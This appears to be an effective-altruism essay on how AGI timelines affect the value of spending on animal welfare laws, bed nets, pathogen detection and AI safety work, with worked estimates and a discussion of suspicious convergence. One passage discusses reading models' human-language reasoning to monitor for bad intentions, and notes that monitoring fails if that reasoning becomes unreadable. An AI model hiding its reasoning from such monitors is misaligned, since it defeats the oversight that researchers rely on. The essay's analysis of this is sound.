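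*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* calls animal welfare laws "slow" interventions because they go on doing good for years, and calls work such as pain relief "fast" because it does nearly all its good at once. In one of its examples, the best fast work does five times as much good as slow work in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. If the benefits of slow work fade by about 5% a year, its total good overtakes that of fast work during the sixth year. If AI arrives before then and wipes out the remaining benefits, the donor would have done more good by choosing fast work.

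Suppose advocates need four years to pass a law against cages, and farmers get another four to comply. Hens then benefit for 20 years, until farmers would have given up cages anyway. Assume a 40% chance that egg farms and the law both survive the arrival of transformative AI, and that a campaign still under way then has half its usual chance of winning. The campaign keeps 20% of its value if AI arrives in 3 years, 46% if it arrives in 10, and 91% if it arrives in 25.

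People in EA disagree about the 40%. One person argued on the EA Forum that a world with aligned transformative AI would have no real farming industry, and that anyone who still kept animals could easily afford to keep them well. An animal advocate replied that most people are almost indifferent to animal suffering, and that foie gras and bullfighting remain legal in many places though nobody needs them. A law that survives could also matter more than it does today if AI makes farming much larger. Suppose 5 percentage points of the 40% are cases in which egg farming grows tenfold under the same law. The campaign then keeps 43% of its value if transformative AI arrives in 3 years and 87% if it arrives in 10, which is roughly double the estimate without those cases.

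Dickens argues in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps* that even if aligned AI has an 80% chance of being good for animals, a 20% chance of neglect would be catastrophic because so many animals could suffer. Dickens suggests persuading AI companies to test how their models treat animals' interests, and looking for protections that advocates could secure quickly. Companies can change their training methods within months, so this might still work if transformative AI arrived in three years.

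AI could also make one legal campaign for animals more valuable and another less. If AI made meat grown from cells very cheap, a law against cages would matter less, because fewer people would buy from farms, while permission to sell the new meat would matter more, because the law would then be the main obstacle. Conrad gives winning that permission as an example of work that gains value if AI speeds up science.

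Pandemic preparedness may be most valuable shortly before transformative AI. Forethought thinks early AI systems might raise the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic before more advanced ones provide better defences. According to notes for an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in January 2026, AI makes people meaningfully better at weapons-related biology, and each new generation of models helps them more. The most dangerous boost goes to people with moderate skills rather than amateurs.

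A hypothetical network for detecting new pathogens takes two years to build and then runs for 20. The example assumes that AI doubles the risk of a pandemic during the five years before it becomes transformative, and that better defences from AI then reduce the network's yearly value to a quarter of its normal level. If transformative AI arrives in 3 years, the network is worth 34% of what it would be worth without these effects, because it runs for only one year of the high-risk period. The figure rises to 80% if transformative AI arrives in 10 years and 110% if it arrives in 25.

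| Project | AI arrives in 3 years | In 10 years | In 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Law against cages | 20% | 46% | 91% |
| Pathogen detection | 34% | 80% | 110% |

The network's figures depend heavily on how much AI raises the risk. If AI quadruples the risk, they rise to 44% at 3 years and 130% at 10. Work that is ready sooner also keeps more of its value. Under the original assumptions, a stockpile of masks that was ready immediately would keep about 51% of its value at 3 years, even though it belongs to the same cause as the network.

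The table leaves out extinction. If AI's arrival had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the nets' figure at 3 years would fall to about 47%, because in half of cases the children would die soon after the nets saved them.

### AI safety work if timelines are long

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under Ord's essay on broad timelines that he expected work aimed at short timelines to "transfer pretty well" to longer ones and to do little harm there. He thought work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if AI came early. He gave no examples. His own timelines were short. He saw a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and he thought most people in the field should focus on short timelines.

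The best evidence for his view is the people this research brings together. Forethought points out that research aimed at transformative AI arriving by an early date builds a community that can turn to other problems if the date passes without it. The researchers Matthews met in 2015 were still doing important work a decade later.

The research itself may not keep its value as well. Today's leading models first learn from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of what people value. Forethought suggests this could make them unusually easy to align. If the AI of 2040 instead learns from scratch by winning strategy games, methods that build on an understanding of human values may be of little use. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord stressed another feature that might not last. Current models reason partly in human language, so researchers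 can read their reasoning and look for signs of bad intentions. Ord thinks research that gives this up for better performance could be among the most harmful AI research ever done. If companies give it up, much of the work on monitoring will lose its value, perhaps long before 2040.

Other work depends on particular companies and politicians. Forethought says that detailed plans using only today's safety techniques are most valuable if transformative AI comes soon. A candidate for state office could be in national politics by 2035, and a safety research community in China could take a decade to develop. People who wait until the early dates have passed to start these slower projects will have lost years of progress.

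As a rough estimate, suppose 40% of the value of short-timeline work comes from training people, 30% from general findings, and 30% from work that applies only to today's models, companies and officials. If transformative AI takes fifteen years to arrive, perhaps 40% of the first two kinds of value survives and 5% of the third, or about 30% overall. The surviving research is also likely to matter less, because governments and universities will have had time to do similar work. If that halves the remaining value, about 15% of the original is left.

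The regret table assumed that a unit of AI work does 3 units of good on short timelines and 0.4 on long ones. Fifteen per cent of 3 is 0.45, which is close to the table's figure for long timelines. If Greenblatt is right and 60% of the work survives instead of 30%, the 0.45 doubles to 0.9. A donor would then need only a 4% chance of short timelines to prefer AI work to proven causes, compared with 20% in the original table. How well AI safety work transfers may therefore matter more to this donor than whether the chance of short timelines is 10% or 30%.

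Greenblatt also claims that short-timeline work does little harm if AI comes late. A commenter objected that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify building the most advanced models themselves, saying they will do it more safely than others. Someone else replied that these companies would race anyway. If the justification does have an effect, it does the most damage when AI would otherwise have come late, because it takes away time that people could have spent preparing.

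Some AI work is less tied to a date. Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that their demand makes sense whichever model is the latest. Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society decided to lift it, and he thinks the United States and China could find ways to check each other's compliance. He cites the Cold War superpowers, which agreed to reduce their bombers and showed they had done so by cutting the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. People had to think for a long time to find that solution, which is a reason to start early even if nobody needs the answer until 2038. Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire, for instance by leaving many developers just below the limit and ready to race when it ends.

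### Suspicious convergence

People can claim that their existing work is valuable whenever transformative AI arrives as a way to avoid changing anything. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and longtime member of the EA community, called the general problem "surprising and suspicious convergence". In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is the best way to improve that too. Eleanor should suspect that Oliver makes both arguments because he likes the opera.

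Lewis's argument is partly statistical. Even when two qualities tend to go together, the option that is best for one is seldom best for the other. Tennis players who serve fast tend to do well, but the player with the fastest serve is not usually the champion. If a donor ranked 100 projects by their value with transformative AI and again by their value without it, and the two values were unrelated, the same project would come first in both rankings only 1 time in 100. The two values are surely related, so the real chance is higher, but a donor whose ranking doesn't change at all between the two cases should wonder why.

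Lewis suggests watching for people who become convinced of something important and then find new reasons for doing exactly what they did before. MacAskill worries that this happens in EA. The movement describes itself as "principles-first", meaning that it follows general principles and isn't committed to any particular cause. He thinks the phrase can become a cover for staying with the existing causes.

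A commenter on Conrad's post raised a version of this objection, finding it "very weird and confusing" that someone could come to expect transformative AI so soon and not reconsider working in another field. Conrad agreed, and had been thinking about it for months. The post was advice for grantmakers who weren't going to switch fields, and Conrad thought few would, since their experience was worth more in their own field and people become attached to their work. Conrad also acknowledged that the whole approach might be "a form of being in denial". Another commenter argued that raising money for other causes could do harm if timelines are short, by distracting funders from AI safety.

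Clatterbuck and a co-author replied that they didn't find it very suspicious that work on other causes, such as detecting pathogens, might also help with the AI transition, because it is easy to see how one leads to the other. They weren't claiming that such work was the best way to make AI go well. When a commenter said it would be surprising if short timelines barely changed which causes were most important, they answered that they didn't want to correct one mistake by encouraging the opposite one. They had not worked out which causes would come first on short timelines, and said that somebody should do so soon.

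The first reply works, but only for modest claims. Lewis himself thinks that these are much less suspicious than claims to be best, and that a biased person can still be right. GiveWell's data on how fast nets wear out support the modest claim that bed nets will keep most of their value, but not the much stronger claim that they are still the best use of this money.

A funder can check for suspicious convergence by asking whether its choices within a cause have changed. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* argues that if only the first year of benefits counted, some fast projects would probably beat the slow ones that funders now prefer. A commenter on the piece suggested that bed nets designed to last one year might be a better buy if they were much cheaper. A malaria funder that takes short timelines seriously but still makes exactly the same grants may not have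 thought it through. Coefficient Giving does better on this test, having sped up its health spending partly because of AI. It also describes its call for proposals on AI and health as part of a wider effort to work out what AI means for its grants.

AI safety researchers should apply the same test to themselves. Lewis couldn't think of good examples of suspicious convergence among people who worked on the far future, and attributed this to his own bias or to how people come to such work. The belief that research meant for transformative AI in 2028 will also be valuable if it arrives in 2040 may be one, since it is convenient for anyone who has already built a career on short timelines.

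### When robust work is still worth less

Nets can keep nearly all their value on short timelines and still be worth less than AI work. The regret table assumes that proven causes do 0.6 units of good on short timelines. If we use the nets' 92% instead, the chance of short timelines above which a donor should prefer AI work rises only from 20% to 22%, so the nets' robustness hardly affects the argument that AI outweighs them. Clatterbuck replied that the right choice also depends on where other people are sending money and effort, and on what a person is unusually good at. This reply helps a malaria specialist more than a donor, who can give to either cause equally easily.

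Ord criticises people who choose the plan they would regret least instead of the one that does the most good. For example, someone may avoid a long project because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made it obsolete. He told Wiblin that this risk might reduce a five-year project's expected value by 20% or even 50%, but that the loss matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives. With a tenfold advantage and a 50% loss, the project is still worth five times as much as an alternative that keeps all its value, so a person should usually take it on despite an even chance of wasting five years.
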